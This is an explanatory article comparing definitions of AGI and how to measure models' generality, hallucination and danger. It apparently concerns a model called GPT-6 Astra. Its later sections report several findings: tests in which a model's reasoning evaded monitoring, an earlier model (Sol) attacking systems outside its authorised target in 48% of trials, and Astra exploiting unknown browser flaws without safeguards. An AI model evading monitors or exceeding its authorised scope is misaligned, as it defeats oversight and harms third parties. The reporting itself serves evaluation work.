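Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, answered Huang's announcement by pointing to a list of ten tasks. He had drawn it up for a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They divided the tasks by the level of human ability required:

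- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write an engaging short biography or obituary without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
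- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The rules allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but not ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide who wins the bet. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

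Ordinary adults or experts could do only six of the tasks, so a system needs at least two from the hardest group to reach eight. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that converting proofs could be one of those two. Even if Astra could also do all six easier tasks, it would still have to produce a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery, which hardly any human could do. Passing would be impressive evidence of generality, but a system that failed could still be as general as most people.

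Artificial G's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a brief news summary, reports that Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of his ten criteria. The summary doesn't identify which ones, so the count is hard to assess. The video-game task is a likely candidate, given Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results.

### Could the definition settle a dispute?

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published a framework for judging definitions of AGI by whether they could settle a public dispute about a particular system. It scores each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

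1. Competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
2. It requires breadth, either across domains that someone has fixed in advance or through success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
3. It is explicit about whether the system must act autonomously or may simply respond to prompts.
4. It sets a precise standard, for example by specifying which humans the system has to match and at what.
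5. It gives comparable results over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't combine any of this into a total.

| Definition of AGI | Testable | Broad | Explicit on autonomy | Precise standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
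| Matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

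The definition under which models score lowest also most easily supports the claim that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones tried out the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. That claim holds if "outperform" means doing better on tasks the claimant picks, but it fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also uses the well-educated adult as its standard but requires a match across the whole range of abilities.

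Aguilera Briones didn't score a definition based on useful and unexpected output. Going by the published rules, it would do badly:

- **Testable: partial.** A user can write down her expectations and then try the answer, but the definition doesn't settle how to combine usefulness with surprise.
- **Broad: low.** A few successes at one kind of task are enough, so AlphaGo would qualify.
- **Explicit on autonomy: partial.** The reference to "users" implies that answering a prompt counts, but leaves this unstated.
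- **Precise standard: low.** An evaluator can decide whose expectations count after seeing the results.
- **Stable: low.** People's expectations change as they get used to a model.

This definition scores barely better than the weakest one in the table. An evaluator could raise its precision and stability scores to partial by naming a field and a year in advance, and its breadth score by requiring useful surprises in several unrelated fields. It would then score as well as the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is still not good enough for a contract or a law.

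Aguilera Briones alone designed the criteria, chose the definitions and scored them, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other evaluators would agree. The framework's assessments of AI systems also rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The best competition entry at that time had solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas Astra has since scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2. The dated evidence doesn't affect the table, which only rates the definitions.

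### What a score leaves out

Suppose the hydrologist counts a model's useful surprises and gets to 30. Her count doesn't include the times it confidently told her something false. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured this kind of error with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The models had no search tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. The hallucination rate is

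*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of wrong answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the formula, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did slightly worse, with a rate of 59% reported by Artificial Analysis in November 2026. If a model with that rate got 600 of 1,000 questions right, it would give wrong answers to 236 of the other 400. A user who could look things up would catch some of these errors, but only if she thought to check.

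A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve that by declining to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues therefore also subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and GPT-6 Astra led this index with 44. But a model that got 44% right and declined the rest would score 44, and so would one that got 72% right and 28% wrong. The index doesn't distinguish between these two models, though the difference would matter to a hospital buying one.

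Averages similarly hide weaknesses. Astra averages 70.5% across FrontierMath, OSWorld and AutomationBench, but that figure doesn't show how far apart the three scores are. A measure of useful work can also leave out reliability. According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the user needs 80%.

An adaptability score is incomplete without a description of the test setup, since changing the harness changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result by 37 points. The mechanism criterion doesn't give a score. In one game, Astra's notes recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize reasonably took such notes as a sign that Astra had built a working model of the game, but nobody has a scale for comparing them with another model's notes. Written reasoning may also become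 less informative. In tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, and attributed this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

### Matching the definition to the purpose

A low score in Aguilera Briones' framework means that a definition is a poor basis for a public verdict, though it may still be right about intelligence. Someone with another purpose, such as forecasting or deciding when to take precautions, would weigh the framework's criteria differently.

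Someone choosing a tool can use the most personal definition, because she is judging only for herself. If she wants ideas, she should count useful surprises on her own problems and keep a separate count of confident errors. If she wants routine work done, she can ignore surprise and check the work. Overall rankings are a poor substitute for either test. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies led in the six subject areas they tested, and they advise choosing a model for the job at hand. For example, on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse, so a firm that mostly needs polished slides might be better off with Sol, the older model.

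Forecasting AI's effects on work requires measures of useful work and evidence about what employers do. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Huxiu also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. A model's benchmark scores would not have predicted both results. Competence at separate tasks also doesn't guarantee that a system can run a business. A San Francisco shop managed by AI fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

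Generality and adaptability are the most suitable definitions for scientific comparison with people, because researchers can give people and models the same tasks. Researchers first need to establish that a test measures the same thing in both, and Aguilera Briones points out that a test's long use with people doesn't establish this. For example, a memory test may measure a person's memory but mainly reflect how much text a model's harness keeps. Research on mechanism produces no ranking, but it can help by showing whether people and models solve the problem in similar ways.

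### Why users' surprise is a poor guide to danger

Someone assessing a system's danger needs to know, before anyone tries, the most harm it could help its most skilled or ill-intentioned users do. Ordinary users' surprise is poor evidence of this, because most of them never ask for anything dangerous and safeguards block many of those who do. The version of Astra that OpenAI launched refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show how to attack a flaw in software. Someone who used it every day for spreadsheets would not learn whether it could write one.

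OpenAI therefore had experts test Astra without its production safeguards. The model could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers that developers had specially protected against attack. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework.

Surprise also has little to do with the amount of harm. If security experts expect a model to be able to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack scores nothing for unexpectedness but does just as much damage. Usefulness is no better as a warning, because the criterion measures it after somebody has tried the output, which is too late if the output is an attack.

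Averages can also mislead, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. In a test of working out how software operates without its source code, Astra succeeded on 88% of tasks at the first attempt and on 99.2% within four. The most relevant figure for an evaluator is often the best result a determined user could get. She may also want to act on incomplete evidence. Aguilera Briones notes that a threshold for taking precautions can reasonably tolerate false alarms, but a public declaration of AGI should not.

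A model's danger depends partly on its capability, but also on whether it does harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack anything outside the authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra was the better hacker, so ranking the models by ability would have wrongly made it look like the greater risk of this kind.
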